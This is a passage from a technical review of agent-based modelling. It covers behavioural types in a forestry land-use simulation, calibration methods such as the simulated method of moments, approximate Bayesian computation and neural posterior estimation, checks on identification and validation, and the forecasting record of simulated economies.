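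In August 2026, Hotz, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical behavioural heterogeneity shapes the dynamics of an agent-based land use model*, turned the types into simulated agents. Each agent manages one cell of a 101-by-101 grid, either intensively for timber, for conservation, or at a medium intensity that serves both purposes. In each step, 5% of the cells come up for a possible change. An agent changes its management if the advantage of the new method, given current demand, exceeds a personal barrier. Hotz, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Socio-Psychological Drivers of Land Management Intensity*, had earlier defined this barrier as

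barrier = L/(1 + e^(10x)), where x = w × s + (1 − w) × a − λ × size of the change.

L is the barrier's maximum value, and w is the weight given to neighbours relative to the agent's own attitude. s is positive when more than half of the neighbours already manage their land at the proposed intensity or beyond it. The term a is the agent's environmental attitude, A, for a move towards conservation, and −A for a move towards timber. Inertia, λ, makes large changes harder.

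| Type | L | w | A | λ | Share in North | Share in Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentally Conscious Passives | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental Implementers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 13.1% | 24.7% |
| Traditionalists | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| Maximisers | 0.25 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 20.9% | 16.9% |
| Social Satisfiers | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 32.7% | 50.7% |

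"North" means Finland, Sweden and Latvia, and "Southwest" means Spain and Italy. A Social Satisfier has a barrier of 0.59 when only 20% of its neighbours are at the proposed intensity or beyond. When 80% are, the barrier falls to 0.007 and almost any advantage is enough to overcome it. A Maximiser with evenly split neighbours has a barrier of 0.25 against moving towards conservation and practically none against moving towards timber.

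Hotz and colleagues simulated the two regional mixtures, single-type populations, and a population of "rational" agents with no barrier. All runs used the same artificial landscape, with demand mostly for timber, mostly for services such as recreation and biodiversity, or balanced.

Rational agents split the land into intensive forestry and conservation, and kept switching land suited to neither between the two. Under both mixtures, land use changed more slowly and fluctuated less, and more land was under medium management. When demand was mostly for timber, only the Southwest mixture met it, and it supplied more of both kinds of service than the rational agents. In the other two scenarios, neither mixture fully met demand, and the rational agents supplied the most. The Southwest mixture always supplied more than the North mixture.

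The two mixtures arrived at medium management in different ways. In the Southwest, Social Satisfiers copied one another and formed clusters, but their share of medium management fell after about 40 steps. In the North, inertia kept Passives and Traditionalists in medium management but also made them slower to respond to demand.

The single-type runs showed that a type's behaviour depends on which other types are present. Environmental Implementers on their own moved quickly into conservation at first, much more than in the mixtures. In most settings, however, Maximisers ended up with more conservation than Implementers. Timber ran short because so many Implementers had given it up, and returning to it became worthwhile. Maximisers responded to demand and took up conservation where it was profitable.

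These results should be treated with caution because Hotz and colleagues chose the parameter values by interpreting the survey, which rated each type on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, and took inertia from written descriptions of the types. The appendix also says that Maximisers give neighbours no weight, but the table of parameters gives them 0.1. Anyone using the model should rerun it with other plausible values. Attitude and the weight of neighbours seem the best parameters to concentrate on, because their interaction affected land use most in the study by Hotz, Brown and colleagues.

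The regional shares are also uncertain. The Southwest percentages could come from a sample of as few as 142 people, which would include only four Passives.

Finally, the "rational" agents react to current demand without anticipating one another, like the purchasing managers who all rushed to the same supplier. So some of the mixtures' steadiness may come from having any barrier at all, rather than from differences between people. A run in which every agent had the average barrier would test this. It would also show what averaging hides, because the average environmental attitude is about 0.055 in both regions, although their mixtures of types are very different.

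### From individuals to whole organisations

In the forestry model one person decides for each cell, but in most firms several people do. Puranam and colleagues consider two ways to justify treating a firm as a single agent. If one powerful person makes the decisions, evidence about individuals applies directly, but they think such firms are rare. Otherwise the modeller has to assume that coalitions and routines inside the firm add up to something like individual learning.

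The evidence for the second assumption is uneven. Many studies show that poor performance leads firms to search and change, but there is little direct evidence that firms search locally. Groups also decide differently from individuals. They compete more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other, and their choices in economic games are generally closer to game theory's predictions. In an experiment with an NK task, teams of two searched less locally than individuals and did better. Puranam and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the usual assumptions, but say it is largely a mystery under what conditions individuals and organisations learn and search in similar ways.

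A firm's approval procedure alone can make its decision rule different from that of anyone in the firm. Suppose three managers each independently approve a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If all three must agree, the firm accepts 51% of good proposals and 3% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, it accepts 99% of good proposals and 66% of bad ones. A modeller who has measured the managers should therefore simulate the approval procedure as well. If the firm has recorded enough of its own decisions, the modeller can instead fit a rule to those, which describes the firm rather than its managers.

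### From laboratory stakes to real ones

Participants in a laboratory play for small sums, usually in a task they have never seen before. In a 1982 review cited by Puranam and colleagues, Schoemaker thought expected-utility maximisation might well describe trained people who repeat a well-structured task with important stakes. A rule fitted to students may therefore understate how rational experienced traders are. Simon thought the conditions Schoemaker described were rare inside organisations, so the same rule may describe a manager choosing a new product better than it describes those traders.

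Besides the stakes, the volatility of the environment and the source of risk can also differ outside the laboratory. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* reports average learning rates of 0.4 in stable conditions and 0.6 in volatile ones, so a rate measured in one setting may be wrong for another. An agent whose learning rate rises with volatility would reflect this finding better than one with a fixed rate of 0.5. People also treat risks from other people differently from risks from chance, so a learning rate measured with slot machines may not hold when the results depend on a competitor. According to Puranam and colleagues, most models ignore this difference.

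When a decision is frequent, a modeller can check a parameter value estimated in the laboratory against company records. A purchasing manager, for example, may place hundreds of orders a year. For rare decisions such as mergers, laboratory experiments can suggest the form of the rule, but no individual record is long enough for estimating its parameters.

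## Estimating decision rules from collective outcomes

Researchers often have no record of individual decisions to which they could fit a rule. They may have 100 prices from a share market, for example, but no record of what any investor expected. They can still choose parameter values, run the simulation, and adjust the values until the simulated prices resemble the real ones. Researchers call any such adjustment "calibration", and many reserve "estimation" for procedures that also measure how uncertain the values are.

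Many modellers compare simulated and real data by eye. They adjust the model until it reproduces well-known patterns, such as very large changes in share prices being more common than a normal distribution would predict. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, objects that a very large number of models with quite different rules can reproduce such patterns. Statistical methods instead give each parameter value a score or a probability.

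The share market from the section on forecasting is a convenient test case. Let f be the agents' forecast and p the price, both measured as distances from equilibrium. In each round, agents move their forecast a fraction w of the way to the last price, and p is then a × f plus noise. In the laboratory, a was 20/21, and agents who moved halfway had w = 1/2. Suppose a researcher knows a, has 100 prices and wants to estimate w.

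### The simulated method of moments

A moment is a number that summarises data, such as the variance of prices or the correlation between one price change and the next. The method finds the parameter value that brings the simulated moments closest to the real ones.

1. Calculate the chosen moments, m, from the real data.
2. Pick a value of w and run the simulation several times, each run as long as the real series. Average each moment over the runs to get m(w).
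3. Score the gap as (m − m(w))′ W (m − m(w)). Here W is a matrix of weights, usually the inverse of the covariance matrix of the real moments. It gives imprecise moments less weight and avoids counting overlapping ones twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of w, using the same random seeds each time, and keep the value with the lowest score.

If the errors in the moments are independent, the score is the sum of the squared gaps, with each gap measured in standard errors.

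Suppose the correlation between successive price changes in the real data is −0.35, with a standard error of 0.10. The researcher also uses persistence, the factor by which the correlation between two prices is multiplied for each extra round between them. It is 0.95, with a standard error of 0.03. This model is simple enough that the researcher can calculate both moments from formulas, but they would have to simulate a larger one.

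| w | Correlation of successive price changes | Persistence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.480 | 0.988 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.403 | 0.976 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.247 | 0.964 | 1.3 |
| 1 | −0.024 | 0.952 | 10.6 |

The lowest score, 0.48, is at w = 0.63. Values of w between 0.45 and 0.76 score within 1 of it, which is roughly one standard error either way.

Nearly all of this information comes from the price changes, because persistence varies by little more than one standard error across the whole table. A researcher who matched persistence alone would have chosen w = 1 and could hardly have ruled out w = 0.4.

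The total number of simulation runs is the number of candidate values times the number of runs for each. Simulated moments also vary by chance, which doubles the variance of the estimate with one run per candidate but adds only 5% with 20 runs.

Choosing the moments is the weakest point of the method. Platt calls the choice entirely arbitrary and warns that a given set may miss important dynamics. The choice also depends on the model's purpose. *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing* (2016) uses the method to fit nine parameters of a model of traders, in order to explain the main patterns in financial markets rather than mimic one market exactly. According to *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022), the method is fast, simple and reliable when there are more moments than parameters. But having more moments isn't enough, because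 two that respond to the parameters in the same way contain little more information than one and make the matrix in step 3 hard to invert.

### When two rules fit equally well

In a real market the researcher usually doesn't know a either. To see what prices alone can reveal, one can eliminate the unrecorded forecast from the two equations, which gives

price = (1 − w(1 − a)) × last price + noise − (1 − w) × last round's noise.

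The persistence of prices is therefore 1 − w(1 − a). Agents who move halfway (w = 1/2) in a market with a = 20/21 produce a persistence of 41/42. Agents who expect the last price to repeat (w = 1) produce the same persistence in a market with a = 41/42. So does every other pair with w(1 − a) = 1/42, such as w = 0.1 and a ≈ 0.76. More data on persistence would not distinguish these pairs. This is a failure of identification, which concerns whether the data could distinguish two parameter values or two rules at all.

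The difference matters when somebody uses the model to predict the effect of a change. Suppose a policy brings more producers into the market, which weakens the positive feedback and lowers a to 0.5. The new persistence is 0.75 with w = 1/2 and 0.5 with w = 1. Ignoring new noise, a forecast that starts 10 away from equilibrium is still 3.2 away after four rounds in the first case and 0.6 away in the second.

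The last term of the equation distinguishes the two cases. Agents with w = 1 include the whole last price in their forecast, along with any part due to chance, so a chance rise mostly lasts into the next round. Agents with w = 1/2 include only half of it, so about half of the rise disappears immediately.

| | w = 1/2, a = 20/21 | w = 1, a = 41/42 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Weight on last round's noise | −0.5 | 0 |
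| Correlation of successive price changes | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| Persistence after a falls to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With 100 prices, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.1, so a gap of 0.39 is easy to detect. Matching both persistence and this correlation therefore identifies w and a.

The result depends on describing the noise correctly. Recorded prices may differ slightly from the prices agents react to, for example because some trades take place at the bid and others at the ask. Such errors also make recorded prices jump and fall back. If their standard deviation is 1.43 times that of the market's own noise, the market with w = 1 and a = 41/42 produces recorded prices with exactly the same correlations as the market with w = 1/2 and a = 20/21. Asking a few investors for their forecasts would show which value of w is right. An investor whose last forecast was 40 and who then saw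 a price of 50 will forecast 45 if w is 1/2 and 50 if it is 1.

### Bayesian estimation without a likelihood formula

A Bayesian estimate is a probability distribution over parameter values, called the posterior. The researcher gives each value a probability before seeing the data, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with that value would produce the data. The likelihood for one manager's six orders took a few multiplications to calculate, but nobody can calculate it for most agent-based models, because too many combinations of unseen events could have led to the same price history.

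Approximate Bayesian computation uses runs of the simulation in place of a likelihood formula. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes the core idea as accepting the parameters whose simulated results fall within some tolerance of the observation.

1. Draw a value of w from the prior, for example with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Run the simulation once, for as many rounds as the real series has.
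3. Keep the value if the simulated summary, such as the correlation of price changes, is within a set tolerance of the real one.
4. Repeat until there are enough kept values. They approximate the posterior.

The runs in step 2 must not be longer than the real series, because the scatter in their results represents the uncertainty. If the researcher simulated a million rounds and required a near-exact match to −0.35, the kept values would all lie close to 0.6, and the estimate would look far more certain than an estimate from 100 prices should.

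The procedure needs many more runs when there are several summaries to match. If there are five summaries and each matches independently in one run out of ten, all five match in one run out of 100,000. A looser tolerance accepts poor parameter values, and using fewer summaries may lose information that matters. If the researcher didn't know a and matched only persistence, she would keep pairs of w and a from all along the curve w(1 − a) = 1/42. These pairs would accurately show how little she can learn about w and a from persistence alone, whereas the simulated method of moments would return whichever pair the search reached first.

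Grazzini and colleagues (2017) proposed another approximation. For each candidate value, the program smooths the simulated prices into a density curve, reads off the curve's height at every real price, and multiplies the heights together. This needs no tolerance, but it treats the prices as independent draws and so ignores their order. In the share market, the method could not distinguish w = 1/2 from w = 1 if the size of the noise were unknown, because both markets have the same distribution of prices when the noise in the first has a standard deviation 1.91 times as large. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022) add in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* that the method needs at least one new run for every value it considers, and typically many hundreds of thousands in all.

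### Recovering known parameters

Researchers seldom compared calibration methods before Platt's 2019 study. Platt tested how well each method recovered known parameters, measuring the error as the straight-line distance between the estimates and the true values. The table compares the simulated method of moments, using the better of two search algorithms, with the density method of Grazzini and colleagues. For scale, one column gives the error from ignoring the data and guessing the middle of every permitted range.

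| Model that produced the data | Parameters estimated | Guessing the middle | Simulated moments | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series in which each value depends on the last | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Series with changing volatility | 2 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Series with changing volatility | 5 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Random walk whose noise level changes partway through | 2 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.11 |
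| Traders who switch between forecasting rules | 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Traders who switch between forecasting rules | 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

In two of the six tests, the simulated method of moments did worse than guessing. For the random walk, the true noise levels were 0.1 and 0.2, but both searches estimated each at 1, the top of the permitted range. Platt suggests that moments calculated over a whole series are poorly suited to one whose behaviour changes over time.

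Platt also tested a score that compares how often short patterns occur in the real and simulated series. On the random walk, one search algorithm using this score had an error of 0.10 and the other 0.79. The score was flat over a large region that contained the true values, so the first algorithm came close to them by luck. When two search algorithms disagree, the researcher should suspect a flat score before a faulty algorithm.

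Bayesian estimation performed best in five of the six tests, and Platt concluded that researchers had neglected it. Part of its advantage comes from reporting the posterior mean. When a range of parameter values fits about equally well, the mean tends to fall well inside that range, while a search for the best fit may stop at its edge. Each test also used a single simulated series, so small differences, such as 0.25 against 0.29, may be due to chance. The density method ignores the order of observations, but this did little harm in the simplest test because the size of the noise was known, so the persistence of the values could be inferred from their spread.

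Platt then applied the Bayesian method to a model of the British housing market with about 100 parameters. It recovered four parameters well. When Platt estimated 19, 11 of the estimates were off by at most 15% of the parameter's permitted range, and five were off by more than 35%. Guessing the middle of each range would have put about six of the 19 within 15% if the true values had been spread evenly over their ranges. Platt used only one of the model's output series, and using more might have improved the result.

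### Neural networks that need fewer runs

Dyer and colleagues looked for a way to avoid running new simulations for each candidate value. In neural posterior estimation, the researcher draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulation once for each, and trains a neural network on the resulting pairs of parameters and simulated series. The network learns to turn a series into a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. The researcher then applies it to the real series. In a sequential version, the researcher uses the first result to choose which values to simulate next, so later runs concentrate on plausible ones.

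In a variant called neural ratio estimation, the network learns to distinguish genuine pairs of parameters and series from mismatched ones. If it gives a pair a probability d of being genuine, the posterior probability of the parameters is their prior probability times d/(1 − d).

Dyer and colleagues tested these methods on models simple enough to have a likelihood formula, so they knew the correct posterior. The error in the next table measures how far probability must be moved to turn the estimated posterior into the correct one.

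| Model | Density method: runs | Error | Neural posterior estimation: runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching traders, first setting | 150,000 | 0.690 | 10,000 | 0.477 |
| Switching traders, second setting | 150,000 | 0.304 | 10,000 | 0.154 |
| Three related asset prices | 1,000,000 | 0.364 | 1,000 | 0.099 |

The networks in the table learned their own summaries of each series. When Dyer and colleagues supplied ten standard summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and autocorrelations, the error fell to 0.336 in the first setting but rose to 0.306 in the second, no better than the density method. Statistics that work well for one market may leave out information needed for another.

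Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, reduce the number of simulation runs further by training a second network to imitate the simulation's summaries and using its output as extra training data. On the same model of switching traders, 1,000 real runs and 9,000 imitations took 10 to 16 minutes on average, compared with 65 to 68 minutes for 10,000 real runs. The faster method was also more accurate in the first setting. In the second, its average error was lower but its median error was not, and the imitations usually made the result worse in a controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues used only one simulated series per setting.

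In their second setting, each trading rule has a trend coefficient, which sets how strongly traders extrapolate, and a bias, which shifts their forecast up or down. The correct posterior was narrow for the biases but broad for the trend coefficients. One hundred prices from that market therefore contain little information about how strongly traders extrapolate, and no algorithm can remove that limit.

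A trained network works only for the kind of simulation that produced its training data. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) takes a network trained under one set of conditions and retrains it with a limited number of runs under new ones. Its four retraining methods needed less computation in some settings, but none was consistently more accurate than the others. A researcher who changes the model should test the old network before relying on it.

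Researchers can test posterior estimates without knowing the correct posterior. They draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate data with it, estimate the posterior, and rank the true value among draws from that posterior. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the true value ranks at the top or bottom too often, the posteriors are too narrow. Dyer and colleagues did this 5,000 times for a model with two types of trader and found only minor distortions. The density method would need roughly 10⁸ runs for a similar check.

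### Surrogates for slow simulations

Some models are so slow that even a few thousand evaluations take too long. A surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts the result of a run, or its score, from the parameter values. The researcher fits it to the runs already made, uses it to pick promising values, and then runs the slow model with them.

Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine Learning–Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, use the following procedure.

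1. Run the simulation for 50 random sets of parameter values and train the surrogate on their scores.
2. Let a search algorithm propose 50 new sets, based on the best so far.
3. Have the surrogate rank them, and run the simulation only for the top 25.
4. Retrain the surrogate on all the real scores and return to step 2, for 49 rounds in all.

This takes 50 + 49 × 25 = 1,275 evaluations instead of 2,500. Each evaluation averages 20 runs, so at a minute per run the calculation would take 18 days instead of 35. Step 3 also guards against the typical failure of surrogates, where a search that relies on the surrogate alone settles on a value that looks good only because the surrogate is wrong there.

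Habtemariam and Lee compared 48 combinations of search algorithm, surrogate and score on two models, running each combination five times. On the model of switching traders, every combination with a surrogate was faster than every one without. The most accurate combination with a surrogate had an average error of 0.229, against 0.286 for the most accurate without one. This comparison favours surrogates, because it sets the best of 40 combinations against the best of 8. The best surrogate combination had errors of 0.09, 0.11, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.09 in its five runs, so luck alone could explain the gap. In the statistical tests, the only significant effect of surrogates on accuracy was that the two simplest types reduced it under one search algorithm.

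A surrogate did not have to predict scores well, since the second-best combination used one that was less accurate than guessing the average score every time. Habtemariam and Lee explain that the search uses only the surrogate's ranking of proposals, which can be sensible even when the predicted scores are wrong. Another possibility is that discarding half the proposals does little harm, however they are chosen. A control that discarded 25 proposals at random would distinguish these explanations.

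The second model, of firms that search for new technologies, has seven parameters. All six combinations of a genetic algorithm with a moment-based score ended with the same error on this model, 6.587. Habtemariam and Lee attribute the tie to a score that is nearly flat around its best value, where a surrogate has nothing to learn. Their measure of error is also hard to interpret for this model because it mixes units. The number of firms ranges from 10 to 100, while five of the other parameters have ranges no wider than 1.2. An estimate that is off by 17 firms gives an error of 6.4 even if the other estimates are perfect. Dividing each error by the width of the parameter's range, as Platt did for the housing model, avoids this problem.

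Researchers have also improved the search itself. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) calculates how the output changes with each parameter and uses this to direct the search. It recovered the known parameters of Axtell's model of firm formation from three series: average effort, average firm size and average output. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a language model directs the calibration of a disease model with ten parameters. It matched or beat a specialised optimiser with about a seventh of the evaluations. Without constraints on the parameters, however, the calibrated probabilities were incoherent and oscillated, so a better search does not by itself produce plausible parameters.

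### Choosing what to match, what to fix and what to report

Before fitting anything, the researcher should vary each parameter across its plausible range and see which outputs respond, as in the first table of this section. If none does, the researcher can't estimate that parameter from the data. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes this problem in Sugarscape, a model of agents who gather food on a grid. How far the agents could see had little effect on the output, so the researchers allowed only two very different ranges of vision, 1 and 6. That is acceptable for testing a method, but a researcher with real data can't change people's traits to make estimation easier and has to find another output to match.

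Fixing a parameter from direct evidence removes it from the search. Platt notes that many parameters, such as the ages of homeowners or the net worth of firms, can come straight from the data, and the British housing model took many of its values this way. The fixed value has to be accurate, though, because a small difference in it can change the other estimates. With a persistence of 41/42, fixing a at 0.95 gives w = 0.48 and fixing it at 0.97 gives w = 0.79. When agents differ, the researcher can estimate just the mean and spread of a parameter, as Evans and Ganesh did.

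The random draws used in the search can make a fit look better than it is. *Economic World Model* (2026) calibrated a simulated economy to the years 2015 to 2019, judging each candidate by three random runs. The best candidate reduced the error by 45.1% on those runs but by only 33.0% on five new runs over the same years, so part of the apparent improvement came from fitting the random draws in the original runs. Testing on runs with new seeds corrects for this and takes little extra computation, though a test on later years is harder to pass.

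Finally, the researcher should report every parameter value that fits about as well as the best one and run the policy experiment with each. In the share market with an unknown a, reporting only the best estimate of w would hide that persistence after the policy could be 0.5, 0.75 or, with w = 0.1, as high as 0.95. If the predictions vary too widely to be useful, they also show what to measure next, in this case a few investors' forecasts.

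## Testing whether the model can be trusted

A model that fits its data can still contain a programming error, owe its result to a few lucky runs, or mislead anyone who uses it to study a new situation. Checks on the code come first, because a mistake there undermines every later test. Comparisons with new evidence come last, because they take the most work. Steinbacher and colleagues argue that the validation of agent-based models too often stays rudimentary. How much validation a model needs depends on its purpose. A simulation that only illustrates an idea, like Schelling's, needs the checks on its program and settings, while a model for forecasting or policy needs all the checks.

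### Does the program do what the paper says?

Verification means checking whether the program follows the stated rules, and validation means checking whether those rules describe the world well enough. The easiest verification test is a case small enough to work out by hand. For example, a program for local search on the furniture maker's landscape should give an average of 0.733. Extreme settings also have predictable results. Purchasing managers who know the true delivery rates should all order from A when choice noise is close to zero, and split evenly when it is very large. In a simulated economy every payment needs a recipient, so the total amount of money should change only when banks make loans or borrowers repay them. An error that loses 0.1% of the money each period removes about 45% of it over 600 periods.

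Someone else should also rebuild the model from its published description, because this can reveal steps the paper leaves out, as happened with March's model.

Tests can also be too easy to pass, so when every check passes, a reviewer should ask which of them could have failed. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) audited a benchmark that compares a central planner with simulated markets. The planner won in all ten training worlds, with an average loss of 0.10 against 0.31 for the ordinary market, and in all five held-out worlds. A rerun reproduced the main figures exactly. But the planner, unlike the market firms, used the table of which industries supply which. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. In a typical world 41% of the sectors had no firm, close to the roughly 39% expected from scattering 140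 firms at random over 150 sectors. The program reported several audit results as successes without testing anything.

### Are there enough runs?

In the earlier example, a furniture maker averaged 0.763 with a rough map of the sales channels and 0.733 without one. Each run ends at either 0.6 or 0.8, so if a modeller does only 20 runs with the map and 20 without, the average with the map will fail to be higher about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 140 runs of each.

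The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. But with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The modeller should therefore first decide what size of difference matters, then run the program until the margin is that small.

In May 2026, Blando and colleagues used a program called MultiVeStA to determine how many runs they needed for precise estimates from the Keynes+Schumpeter model, the simulated economy in which Dosi and colleagues had tested forecasting rules. The program kept starting new runs until the margin of error for the average across runs was within half a percentage point for unemployment, 0.3 points for growth, and 0.05 points for one firm's market share. In most cases unemployment took about 2,300 runs. With the customary 50 runs, the margin would have been about 3.4 points,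 which is large when unemployment averages about 4%. That margin applies to a single moment in the run. Averages over many periods vary less, so 50 runs may be enough for those.

### Does the result survive other parameter values?

Blando and colleagues varied twelve parameters one at a time, giving each six values. Each run lasted 600 steps. They discarded the first 100 and recorded the results at every tenth step from 101 to 591. The six values of each parameter form 15 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs differed significantly in unemployment at the last recorded step, and how often pairs differed over the later part of the run. Unemployment is about 3.9% under the standard settings.

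| Parameter | Pairs that differed at the end (of 15) | Share of late comparisons that differed | Lowest unemployment reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' capital requirement | 15 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Firms' inventory target | 15 | 100% | 3.9% |
| Tax rate | 15 | 97% | 0.6% |
| Banks' initial markup on loans | 13 | 89% | 0.6% |
| Weight in the adaptive rule | 12 | 81% | 3.4% |
| Weak trend coefficient | 10 | 62% | 3.8% |
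| Strong trend coefficient | 10 | 62% | 3.9% |
| Spread of firm sizes | 6 | 27% | 3.8% |
| Weight in the anchor rule | 5 | 40% | 3.9% |
| Memory of past errors (η) | 3 | 16% | 3.8% |
| Readiness to pick the better rule (β) | 1 | 1% | 4.0% |
| Inertia in switching (δ) | 0 | 6% | 3.9% |

At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one difference in 15 pairs, so β and δ had no detectable effect at the end. The unemployment curves for different tax rates and capital requirements separated early and stayed apart. Effects on growth were intermittent. Tax rates differed in their effect on growth in 27% of late comparisons but in only one pair at the last step, so testing only the last step would have missed most of these differences. The firm's market share responded most to the inventory target, but establishing this took about 14,000 runs per setting.

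Some results are implausible for a real economy. Abolishing the tax reduced unemployment to 0.6%. Making loans more expensive at the start, through a higher markup, also lowered unemployment, while requiring banks to hold more capital raised it. Blando and colleagues suggest that taxes reduce the profits firms can invest, but they do not explain the effect of the markup. Anyone who wants to use the model for advice on taxes or banking should first trace these effects through the program.

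The weak effect of β may also come from the range of values tested, because firms in this model still choose almost at random at a β of 0.8. Testing a β of 10 or 50 might have shown a stronger effect. Because the study changed one parameter at a time, it also could not detect parameters that matter only in combination.

### Does it survive another order of moves, or another rule?

Axtell's remedy of shuffling the sequence of agents in each period gives every agent exactly one turn per period. Axtell and Farmer describe two common alternatives. In random activation, the program picks an agent at random for each turn. In a simulation of 1,000 managers with 1,000 turns per period, about 368 managers would place no order in a given period and 264 would place more than one. In Poisson activation, each agent acts at its own random times. The choice of scheme changes the results of some models,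 and there is almost no evidence about which is closest to real behaviour.

Letting everyone move at the same moment is riskier still. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid who copied their most successful neighbour, and found that cooperators and cheats could coexist indefinitely. When Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance let the players update one at a time, cooperation died out. The furniture maker's three department managers had the same problem, going round in circles when they all decided at once. A modeller should run at least two updating schemes and report both if their results differ.

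Replacing the behavioural rule is a harder test than changing its coefficients. In Dosi and colleagues' runs, average unemployment was about 2% when firms switched among simple rules and 21% when they used regressions. Blando and colleagues turned the regression rule off, so their table does not include the largest known effect of forecasting in that model. A sound test replaces the rule with another that uses the same information, and with a nearly random one as a lower benchmark. If the conclusion changes, the modeller needs direct evidence about which rule people follow.

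### Why matching known patterns is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher thinks a rule is equally likely to be right or wrong. The right rule would reproduce some known pattern, such as occasional very large price changes, 95% of the time, and wrong rules would do so 80% of the time. Finding the pattern then raises the researcher's confidence in the rule only from 50% to 54%. If wrong rules reproduced the pattern only 10% of the time, confidence would rise to 90%. Three independent patterns that wrong rules each reproduce 80% of the time would raise it only to 63%. A pattern adds even less if the modeller chose the parameters to reproduce it.

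Matching patterns at several levels is a harder test, because a rule that gets the total right can get the individuals wrong. *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Wunder, Suri and Watts, 2013) used data from almost a hundred games in which more than 150 people chose how much to contribute to a common fund. A model with just three parameters predicted average contributions extremely well but the full distribution of contributions very badly. For example, if half the players give everything and half give nothing, a rule by which everyone gives half predicts the average exactly but is wrong about every player.

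Axtell and Farmer helped to build a model of the Washington, D.C. housing market between 2000 and 2010 that had to match several data series at once. It reproduced the price bubble and did reasonably well on the number of homes for sale, the time they took to sell, the gap between asking and sale prices, and the size of mortgages relative to home values. It did not closely match the share of households that owned their homes, almost surely because the modellers had very little data on renting. The poor match is a reason not to use the model for questions about renters. The modellers also calibrated it to the same decade, so the good matches do not show how it would have done in the next one.

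### Predicting behaviour nobody has seen yet

One way to test a model on new behaviour is to hold back part of the data. Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, collected 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used one equation for a player's first move and another for later moves, which depend on the rules of the game and on what both players did last time. They fitted both equations to 29 versions, predicted the 30th, and repeated this for every version. The model got 86% of individual decisions right and did better than a version of experience-weighted attraction designed for unseen games.

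That figure comes from predicting one move at a time from what the players had actually just done, so it is easier to reach when people repeat themselves. Nay and Vorobeychik therefore also simulated whole games from the rules alone, to predict average cooperation and how it changed over time. Holding out one version at a time is also a fairly lenient test, because eight of the 30 versions came from one experiment and six each from two others. Holding out a whole experiment would better test how well the model predicts behaviour with new participants and procedures.

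Predicting the results of an experiment before anyone has run it is stronger evidence, because the modeller cannot adjust the model to fit them. In *Social Preferences, Learning, and the Dynamics of Cooperation in Networked Societies*, Cotla (2016) ran experiments in which people on a network contributed to common funds, and built boundedly rational agents from the results. Cotla then changed the set-up, used the agents to make numerical predictions, and tested these in new experiments with people, before using the agents to study how cooperation develops in networks. Axtell and Farmer report good agreement between the predictions and the new results, but they give no figures, and Axtell supervised Cotla's dissertation.

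Such tests can also give mixed results. Arifovic, Diao and Hanaki (2023), in *An individual evolutionary learning model meets Cournot*, fitted a learning model to a market in which three firms repeatedly chose how much to produce. They used it to predict how behaviour would change with the feedback participants received and with the number of firms. New experiments confirmed the predicted effect of feedback with three and four firms but not with two, and only partly confirmed the predicted effect of the number of firms. These results give modellers some confidence in using the model for markets of three or four firms, but not for markets of two.

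### The forecasting record of simulated economies

Modellers test economic models by forecasting because nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy, but for decades they mostly fitted them to past data. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces this approach to a 1974 model by Barbara Bergmann, which could fit American statistics from 1967 to 1970.

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built the first agent-based model to forecast data it had not used about as well as standard models. They compared it with a vector autoregression, which predicts each economic variable from recent values of all of them, and with an equilibrium model in which households and firms optimise. Their model represents Austria with 8.8 million agents and needs 500 runs, according to Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output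 Tables Alone*. Equilibrium models are a fairly weak benchmark, since Jaraiz cites research that finds them no more accurate than simple statistical methods beyond one quarter ahead.

*BeforeIT.jl* (2025) describes software built on the model. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the test to 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the original, thanks to more realistic rules, more detailed data and systematic calibration. In its example, which covers Austria from 2015 to early 2018, the new model forecast consumption well when the researchers estimated its parameters by neural posterior estimation. No model in the comparison forecast investment well, including a simple one that extrapolates from the previous quarter.

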